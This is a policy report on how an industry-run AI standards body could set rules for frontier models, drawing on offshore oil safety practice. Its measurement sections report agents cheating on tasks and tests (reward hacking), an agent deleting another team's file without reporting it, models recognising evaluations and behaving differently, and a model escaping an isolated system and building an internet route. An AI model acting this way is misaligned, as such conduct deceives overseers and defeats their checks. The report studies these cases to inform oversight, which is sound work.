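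The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement to fix prices or limit output without considering its benefits. For most product standards, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The authority could probably require members to test models for hacking ability with fairly little legal risk. An agreement not to release a stronger model before a certain date would look much more like a limit on output. The measures that would slow a dangerous race most directly are therefore the riskiest for companies to agree on by themselves.

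A 2004 law gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work, and a body that notifies the government pays at most actual damages instead of triple damages. But the law does not protect the companies that take part, and it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures like API's. A closed group of three competitors would probably not qualify. If it admitted weaker companies to qualify, its standards could fall to the level every member would accept, as API's reportedly did.

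Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would suit testing and incident reports, which courts would probably accept anyway. An agreed delay would be much legally safer for the companies if a government ordered it.

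### Developers outside the authority

INPO could cover its whole industry because nobody can run an American reactor without a federal licence, but AI developers outside the AI authority can release what they like. If Congress or an agency made the authority's standards binding, Meta and Amazon would have to follow them, just as offshore operators outside the center must follow RP 75, but Chinese developers would not have to. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to hesitate before accepting an American body funded by industry.

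Outsiders also limit what the members will accept. When the best open-weight model is 93 days behind, a leading company could lose up to a third of its lead by waiting 30 days before each release. The loss may be smaller, because some Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and would have to wait for them too. Still, the members will be tempted to shorten the tests whenever an outsider gets close.

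The authority could still run the tests it requires of its members on any open-weight model and publish the results. Business customers and the cloud companies that host such models could then refuse models that did badly. INPO keeps its grades private because its members and their insurer can act on them, but an AI authority would have to publish its grades to put any pressure on developers that never joined.

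## Whether frontier AI risk can be measured

Published grades would pressure developers only if customers and regulators trusted the grades. It is easy to grade the wrong thing, because each score covers only part of what determines the risk. For example, a model that scores high on a hacking test may do the public little harm, and a model that rarely cheats at its work may still be a great help to criminals.

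### Capability, propensity, exposure and risk

Capability is what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. Propensity is how often it does something harmful or dishonest in ordinary conditions. Exposure is how vulnerable the world is to the harm, which depends on how many people attempt it, how many weak targets they can find, and how soon anyone stops them. (In an incident record, exposure means only the amount of activity.) Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, as defined in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper on how AI companies could decide what level of risk to accept.

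| Quantity | Example from a well | Example from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The pressure and flow the oil reservoir can produce | Whether a model can break into a well-protected network without help |
| Propensity | How often cement fails to seal | How often an agent cheats on ordinary work |
| Exposure | The number of wells, the people on the rig, the distance to the coast | The number of attackers, the state of their targets' defences |
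| Risk | The chance of a blowout in a year, and its cost | The damage to expect in a year from AI-assisted break-ins |

Capability, propensity and exposure can change independently. A developer can train a more capable model that also cheats less, while its customers leave their computers as badly protected as before. Propensity matters most for accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. For deliberate misuse, capability and exposure matter more, because the harmful intent comes from the attacker.

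### A pressure test on a well

A test named in a prescriptive standard has to meet three requirements. A worse result has to mean a greater risk of harm. Different laboratories testing the same thing have to get about the same result. And the pass mark has to be justifiable.

To test a well's steel casing, the crew pumps fluid into it up to a set pressure, closes the valves and watches the gauge. Under US offshore rules, the casing fails if the pressure drops by more than 10 per cent in 30 minutes, for example from 5,000 psi to below 4,500 psi.

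This test meets all three demands fairly well. Casing that leaks during the test could also leak when oil and gas push against it. Any crew with a working gauge should get nearly the same reading. The 10 per cent figure is partly a convention, but engineers can explain why it isn't zero (trapped air or cooling fluid can lower the pressure a little) or 50 per cent.

The test covers only one part of one well and does not measure the yearly risk of a blowout. API's standards work without a good estimate of that risk because they rely on many small measurements like this one. Even a good measurement is useful only if people interpret it correctly, and the crew at Macondo explained away a reading that could only have meant a leak.

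### What models can do

The best recent evidence on capability is a hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a computer with access to the network but no passwords. Its goal was to take control of the Windows computers in the company's research division by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective.

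| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success counts come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The title refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, but it is enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. The calculation is the same as for a safety test in which every answer is safe, with successes in place of safe answers.

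The result is harder to apply to other networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. These conditions made the task easier than an attack on a company with an alert security team. But Zero Energy lacked the old equipment and careless users that make many real networks easier to attack, and a larger budget, better supporting software or a human adviser could also have improved the models' results. The test shows that the models have the ability, but not how likely an attack on a real company would be to succeed.

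Two evaluators reached different conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra can defeat hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives the model perfect average scores on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software weaknesses, but only 52 per cent on evading detection. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later watched the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because the two organisations built different targets and have no common definition of "hardened". If a standard had barred the release of any model that could defeat hardened targets, GPT-6 Astra could have been released under Irregular's results but not under AISI's.

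The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the attack. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, a program that directs a model through a task, then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The firm sells cybersecurity services and so gains from alarm, but this finding undermines its own ranking. A pass mark for a model would mean little unless the standard also specified the harness, the tools and the budget.

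Government testers are working to make AI evaluations comparable. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first joint guidance from a network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. The guidance covers practices including the settings for running a model, the rules for scoring it, and repeated attempts to bring out its full ability. If evaluators follow it, two laboratories should at least be able to find out why their results differ. The network has not yet agreed on best practice for evaluating agents, which is where the dangerous results come from.

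### Tests that wear out

AI tests lose value as models improve and as test questions leak into training data, whereas a pressure gauge keeps working from one oil well to the next. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, asks models to fix real software faults. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A model's score could therefore reflect memorized solutions or faulty marking as well as programming ability.

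GPT-6 Astra's hacking scores show how large the effect can be. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench test. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with weaknesses discovered in the previous three months, the score fell to 39.0 per cent. A committee that had written "below 50 per cent on ExploitBench" into a standard would have had to choose between the original test, which no longer separated strong models from very strong ones, and the rebuilt test, which would be out of date within months.

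A harder test may take models longer to solve, but possibly not much longer. AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI ran them on it. The standard would need to specify the level of ability it covers and let a laboratory replace the test when it becomes too easy. The laboratory would then have to show that the new test is as hard as the old one, which nobody has to do for a pressure gauge.

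The way testers count successes also changes the result. Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) from 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when a question counted only if the model got it right across repeated tries and close variants. A standard has to specify how to count successes, because the right measure depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants to misuse a model can discard its failures and needs it to succeed only once, so the relevant measure of capability is the best result over many tries. A hospital that relies on the model needs the consistent score.

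### How often models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes a measure of propensity. Its researchers gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

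| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Differences near the top are less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, plausible rates range from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If a standard set the limit at 5 per cent, the model would pass with its measured rate of 4.1 per cent, although its true rate in these scenarios might be well over the limit. More runs would narrow this range. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers,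 so a standards body would want a second laboratory to repeat the tests.

A second laboratory might get very different numbers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises from Cybench, a widely used test. When models were not warned against cheating, they cheated in 37.1 per cent of their successes, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 per cent of its records, and another study found it in 3.4 per cent of successful ones. Part of the gap with NIST arises because NIST counted all records and Kouremetis counted only successes, but successes with cheating still make up about 15 per cent of all attempts in Kouremetis's audit. The rest must come from differences in the models, the set-up and how hard the auditors looked.

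Cheating also distorts measurements of capability. The average model in Kouremetis's audit passed 41.5 per cent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly, and some models passed up to five times as many as they solved honestly. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but a warning made four models cheat more often. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least occasionally in AISI's hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent.

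An auditor has to recognise cheating to count it. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and the AI models that often do this job can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants a loophole in each task, so that a program can check whether the agent used it. This makes the count more repeatable but limits it to the planted loopholes.

The strongest reason to doubt a single cheating rate comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School study of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the checks was faulty, so that honest code failed it. An agent could report the fault or break the instructions by writing code that tricked the check. Agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. When Vaid put agents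 in teams with a shared record of earlier work, 4 per cent cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94 per cent cheated if it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Much smaller changes also had large effects. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose record was just as empty but who were not told this. Catching cheats did not reliably stop later ones. An AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those mostly rejected cheats then cheated too.

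Some models resisted copying cheats, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study with a different design in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. All these tasks were programming problems with one faulty check, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is still unknown how often a first cheat occurs in real teams of agents.

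A propensity figure therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and developers have nothing like the physics that engineers use to predict which changes of setting will matter. Before an experiment like Vaid's, few people would have guessed that one sentence about how the checks work could change the cheating rate so much.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are even less reliable if the model knows that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed each of 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked it which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

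Even this measurement is not fully repeatable. The score depended partly on which model had written the answers in the real conversations, enough to change the ranking of the models being measured, so Li and colleagues had to correct for it. They measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers unprompted that it might be in a test and behaves differently as a result.

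The evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that give instructions to simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, 24 per cent of its hazardous tasks ended unsafely, compared with 39 per cent when it did not. If these figures held generally and a model recognised half of its tests, the tests would show an unsafe rate of about 32 per cent when the rate in real use was 39. But the comparison does not prove that suspicion made the model more careful, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests, and a model might refuse those anyway. In one episode, a model suspected a test, considered refusing, and then did what the operator had asked because it thought that was probably the expected response.

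*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that directly changed how aware models were of being tested. In some, this changed the models' behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing a remark about being tested had little or no effect on the answers. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so such remarks are an imperfect sign of awareness.

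At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The paper also describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This worked on a model built for the purpose, and it requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers rarely give to outsiders. A standards body run by the developers would be better placed than most to arrange that access.

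### How exposed the world is

A model's refusal rate is not enough to establish how likely the model is to contribute to damage, because it covers one attempt at a time and only one layer of protection. The developer's other safeguards and the victim's own defences can also prevent damage. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement for a single request, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

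Much less is known about the victims. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of simulated attacks on two organisations. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that CISA's testers got into both. A water facility quickly detected and blocked them, but a government organisation failed to act on its own alerts. The same attacker would have had much more success against the government organisation. Estimating how many organisations nationwide would react like the water facility would take hundreds of such exercises.

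User reports can't establish how often AI agents cause serious harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody knows how many uses the complaints came from, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a minor annoyance. The complaints are also unverified, but if even a few of the 121 are accurate, agents do serious damage outside laboratories.

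Exposure is the least measured of the first three quantities, and an AI standards body can do the least about it, because no developer can inspect the networks of every potential target.

### A thousandfold range

A made-up example shows what this does to an estimate of risk. Suppose criminals use an AI model to attack a certain kind of company. Analysts believe that there will be between 10 and 100 attempts a year, that each has between a 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of success, and that a success does between $10 million and $100 million of damage. The expected yearly loss is the product of the three:

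- at the low end, 10 × 0.001 × $10 million = $0.1 million
- at the high end, 100 × 0.01 × $100 million = $100 million

Each of the three guesses is reasonable and spans only a factor of ten, but multiplying them gives a thousandfold range. The low end is one successful attack a century, and the high end is one a year.

The range narrows if the three factors are unlikely to reach their extremes together. If they are independent and every part of each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the expected loss has a 90% chance of falling between about $0.5 million and $21 million, which is still a factor of 46. But the factors may not be independent. A better model could raise both the chance of success and, by making attacks cheaper, the number of attempts.

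Better tests of the model can only partly narrow the estimate of risk. Even if a test measured the chance of success exactly, the estimate would still span a hundredfold range, because the number of attempts and the amount of damage depend on criminals and victims. No test of a model alone can measure the chance of success exactly, because that chance also depends on the target. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in every run, but its chance of success against the water facility could be close to zero.

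### Letting a tolerable risk set the capability limit

Other industries set limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Engineers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of parts they can test separately, rather than by flying billions of hours without an accident. AI developers cannot do the same with a model.

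Koessler and colleagues distinguish three limits that a rule could use. A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act uses one of 10^25 operations to pick out models that may pose a "systemic risk". Compute is easy to measure, even before training ends, but it is a poor measure of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use this threshold only as a first filter. A capability threshold applies once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. A risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, comes closest to what people care about but is the hardest to check.

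Their proposal is to use the risk threshold to decide where the capability threshold should be:

1. A company, or preferably a regulator, decides how much of a particular harm is tolerable.
2. Analysts trace the paths from a model's abilities to that harm and estimate the likelihood of each step.
3. They work out at which level of ability the harm would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back under.
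4. The company tests its models for that ability and applies those safeguards when a model reaches it.

The company then makes its everyday decisions from capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates, but it has a reason for the capability level that triggers a safeguard. Koessler and colleagues think that stating the tolerable risk in advance would also make it harder for a company to build a model and then decide that its risk is acceptable. But estimating AI risk is extremely hard, companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, and someone has to weigh harms against benefits that fall on different people. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

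As the example above shows, the method cannot yet turn a risk threshold into a precise capability threshold. Suppose a regulator tolerates an expected loss of $10 million a year. If attackers make 100 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage, the model can give them at most a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt. If they make 10 attempts and each success causes $10 million of damage, a 10 per cent chance is tolerable. Until somebody narrows the estimates of attempts and damage, analysts can justify any capability limit within that hundredfold range.

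Researchers have since tried to supply such estimates. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Experts, and AI systems imitating experts, derive these estimates from scores on hacking tests. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from the ranges they give, much as in the calculation of the factor of 46. The method makes every assumption visible, so critics can dispute each number separately. But converting a test score into a real attacker's chance of success still depends on judgement.

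The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for biology in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With controls on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell back to 0.4 per cent. The study links a testable capability to a risk and to the safeguards that would offset it, as Koessler and colleagues asked. The increase from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, which can be compared with the cost of the screening.

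These figures are opinions about an event with very few precedents, so nobody can check them against a record. Most participants also expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but a follow-up test indicated that an OpenAI model had already done so in April 2025. Their error about the speed of AI progress is a reason to treat 1.5 per cent as a rough guide, though it doesn't prove that they misjudged the danger.

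### Decisions that a rough measurement can support

The case against pass marks for frontier AI is strong, because a test result from one laboratory may not hold at another, or even under slightly different instructions. A fixed pass mark would also give developers a reason to train their models for the test.

But many decisions do not need a precise figure. In the example, a safeguard that halved the expected loss would save between $50,000 and $50 million a year. Wherever the true figure fell in that range, the safeguard would be worth buying at $20,000 a year and not at $100 million. Better measurement matters only for safeguards whose cost falls within the range. The range is wide, but for companies as large as the frontier developers, keeping logs, investigating alarms or properly isolating a test network may well cost less than its lower end.

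OpenAI made a decision of this kind before it released Astra. Its rules set a "Critical" level for hacking, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. After early tests, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level, and put more work into the model's safeguards. It could make this choice without knowing the model's success rate, because it only needed to know that the rate might be high. AISI's results on Zero Energy later supported the Critical rating.

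The French evaluation institute, in guidance that AISI summarises, recommends that testers first ask which results would change the next decision. A rough test is often enough to justify adding protection, because one clear success proves that a model has the ability. A failed test is weaker grounds for removing protection, because the testers may have used a poor harness or too small a budget, or the model may have held back because it recognised the test. Irregular's result would have been a poor reason to relax the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra.

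A standards body could therefore use capability tests now to trigger safeguards, with a margin for what testers may have missed, but not to certify that a model is safe. Propensity tests can support rough comparisons. A company choosing an agent for important work has good reason to prefer one that cheated in about 1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs to one that cheated in more than 50 per cent, but little reason to prefer one at 3 per cent to one at 4 per cent.

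Triggers become less useful once every leading model has passed them. By December 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and a rule based only on whether a model has reached that level will provide no further information about its successors. A developer and its regulator then need to know how well the safeguards work against people who keep trying to get around them, which published refusal rates do not yet show.

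## Which requirements can be written as specific rules now

Asking whether AI is ready for prescriptive standards is too broad, because a standards body writes its requirements one at a time. A committee that can't agree on when a model is safe might still agree on how long a company must keep its logs. It can ask three questions about each requirement:

- Is good practice known?
- Can an outsider check whether a company complies?
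- Will the rule still be right in a year?

Oil engineers can answer yes to all three questions for the pressure test on a well's casing. They would have had to answer no to the first for the negative-pressure test at Macondo, because in 2010 the industry had no agreed way of doing that test.

The remedy depends on which question was answered "no". If nobody knows what good practice is, the committee can only require the company to analyse the problem and defend its solution. If outsiders can't check compliance, the rule costs honest companies money without restraining dishonest ones. If only the details will go out of date, the committee can put them in an annex and revise it more often than the rest of the standard.

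| Requirement | Good practice known? | Outsider can check? | Right in a year? | What a committee could write now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Yes | Yes | Yes | What to keep, and for how long |
| Reporting incidents | Mostly | Partly, since a company can miss or hide one | Yes | A definition, a form and a severity scale |
| Auditor independence | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Limits on financial ties and job moves |
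| Securing weights | For ordinary controls | Partly | The controls, but not their strength | A list of minimum controls |
| Evaluation procedures | For reporting and isolation | Yes | Mostly, if the rule does not fix the test | The contents of a test report |
| Pass mark for alignment | No | No | No | Nothing |

### Records, incident reports and auditors

Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it was able to discover in August 2026 that one of its models had carried out a break-in in January. A rule could require companies to keep the transcripts of all agent runs for two years, together with the model version, instructions and tools used. To check compliance, an auditor could pick some runs from the company's computing bills and ask to see their transcripts. The main objection is customers' privacy, so the committee could start by applying the rule to tests and internal use, where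 both incidents of July 2026 happened.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency CISA have already published voluntary guidance on control incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices, including keeping evidence and notifying the government. It defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident but did not become one.

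These definitions settle some difficult cases. They cover incidents during evaluations, so the break-in at Hugging Face would count, although California's reporting rule did not apply to it. A researcher challenged an early Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, so its escape counts as instructed, but the route it then built to the wider internet does not. Actions that an attacker tricks an agent into taking also count as instructed, so a committee would need a separate category for misuse.

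The word "significant" still needs a scale, like API's threshold of 500 kg of escaping gas. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each company to set its own severity scores and leave common ones for future work. If every company uses its own scale, nobody can compare their incident counts, so even a crude common scale would be better than several refined ones. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common protocols for reporting incidents, so at least one large developer wants more uniformity.

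A committee can borrow rules on auditor independence from older professions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. These rules don't depend on how a model works, and contracts and employment records would show whether an auditor complied.

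Specific rules on how auditors are paid are harder to write. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, so there is no settled practice to prescribe yet. Long waiting periods could also leave too few auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

### Weights, tests and alignment

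Protecting model weights takes both ordinary security measures, such as controlling entry to buildings, and new ones designed for AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*. Many of the ordinary measures can be written as specific rules now. For example, a company can give people and agents access only to what their work requires, and an auditor can compare the access list with the staff list. NIST, NSA and CISA add another measure, finding and restricting any channel through which an AI agent could copy model weights.

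The required strength of protection is harder to specify. The research organisation RAND grades security by the kind of attacker it should stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's article, puts frontier companies at about RAND's Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not nation-states. A standard requiring Level 3 would mostly confirm what the companies already do, and they could not yet comply with one requiring protection against states. Outsiders could test the defences by trying to break in, but a failed attempt would not prove that other attackers would fail too.

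METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers commit to stronger security for their weights as their models approach certain dangerous capabilities. A standard could set minimum controls for every frontier model and require stronger ones as models approach those capabilities. Companies could then no longer change these commitments on their own.

For evaluations, it is easier to standardise the report than the test. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a report by outside testers should disclose: the system tested, its tools and supporting software, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. With this information, a reader could see why Irregular and AISI disagreed about GPT-6 Astra. A rule that fixed the resources would quickly become outdated, because AISI has shown that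 giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability. Models also cheat in hacking tests, so a report that leaves out the checks is of little use.

Rules for isolating a test are newer. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how it designs them. By the start of October, AISI could resume most of its evaluation work, so these measures are practical for a well-funded laboratory.

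NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting agents to an approved list of network addresses "where possible". An auditor couldn't easily check what was possible, so a committee writing a binding rule could instead require a named manager to sign a written reason for each exception. Agents often download tools from the same websites where volunteers maintain open-source software, so an agent limited to approved addresses may still be able to contact those volunteers unless the operator blocks it from posting.

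Alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, fails all three questions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that "alignment is not solved". Outsiders can't rely on test results when models recognise that they are being tested, and a pass mark based on today's signs of misbehaviour might miss next year's. The alternative is to monitor agents and block harmful actions, but Taylor and colleagues also found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. A standard can still require monitoring, as long as it also requires the company to test regularly whether its monitors catch harmful actions.

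### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues use a speed limit to explain the choice between rules and principles. A rule prohibits driving faster than 70 miles per hour, whereas a principle requires driving at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what the rule allows, and the police need only a camera to enforce it. But 70 is too fast in fog and perhaps too slow on an empty road. The principle fits both situations, but somebody has to judge each case.

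Their category of principles includes the performance standards and management-based requirements that the National Academies treat as separate categories, as well as general statements such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure".

The main argument for principles is that companies probably know more than policymakers about which behaviour is adequate. Policymakers need that knowledge to write a good rule, but with a principle they can leave the judgement to the company. American guidance for biological laboratories has rules based on solid knowledge. It assigns each germ a safety level and specifies the precautions for each level, down to the position of the handwashing sinks. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on this system, but for many AI hazards nobody yet knows which specific precautions to require.

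Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement should be at most, and who should specify it. They apply these questions to nine practices:

- scaling up capabilities responsibly
- evaluating models and trying to make them misbehave
- reporting on models and sharing information
- security, including the security of weights
- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- marks that identify AI-generated material
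- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controls on training data

"From Principles to Rules" finds that the right level of detail varies between practices and over time. It recommends starting mostly with principles, writing some requirements as rules immediately, and probably adding more rules later. Regulators and third parties would have to watch closely how companies comply, and governments would urgently have to build expertise.

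The nine practices also differ on the three questions above. A channel for reporting vulnerabilities is easy to prescribe, since a rule can require a public address and set a deadline for replies. Research on risks is much harder to prescribe, because an auditor can check how much a company spent but can't easily tell whether the research was useful.

Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that rejecting them might strengthen the case for more rules. They wrote in 2024, so the events of 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of those assumptions.

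| Assumption | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | AISI did not anticipate how severe Mythos 5's behaviour would be | Supported |
| Many safety practices are at an early stage | Government agencies have published joint guidance on testing and incidents, but alignment remains unsolved | Weakened for procedures |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Developers still know their systems best, but AISI and METR supplied much of the analysis of the July incidents | Weakened a little |
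| Developers' incentives differ from the public's | OpenAI resumed testing before its incident leaders understood the agents' messages, though nobody has shown that commercial pressure was the cause | Probably supported |
| Regulators lack expertise and access | AISI has expert staff but no right to demand a model | Weakened on expertise, supported on access |
| Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | Little experience in AI; the offshore audits point the other way | In doubt |
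| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | Anthropic obeyed an unexplained order within hours, but customers lost two models | Supported for large companies |

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but notes that its access depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill matters more under principles than under rules. A regulator can check compliance with some rules from outside, such as a requirement to publish a document, but it has to see how a company works to judge whether the company has been reasonably careful.

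The two assumptions about developers also have conflicting implications. If companies know most about safety, they should have freedom to choose their methods, but if their interests differ from the public's, some will use that freedom to do less. Schuett and colleagues rely on close oversight to resolve this, so their approach depends on the regulator being able to judge what it sees.

### When a safety case is better than a rule

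A safety case gives a regulator something definite to judge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to prove otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and also explain why following the framework makes the model safe enough.

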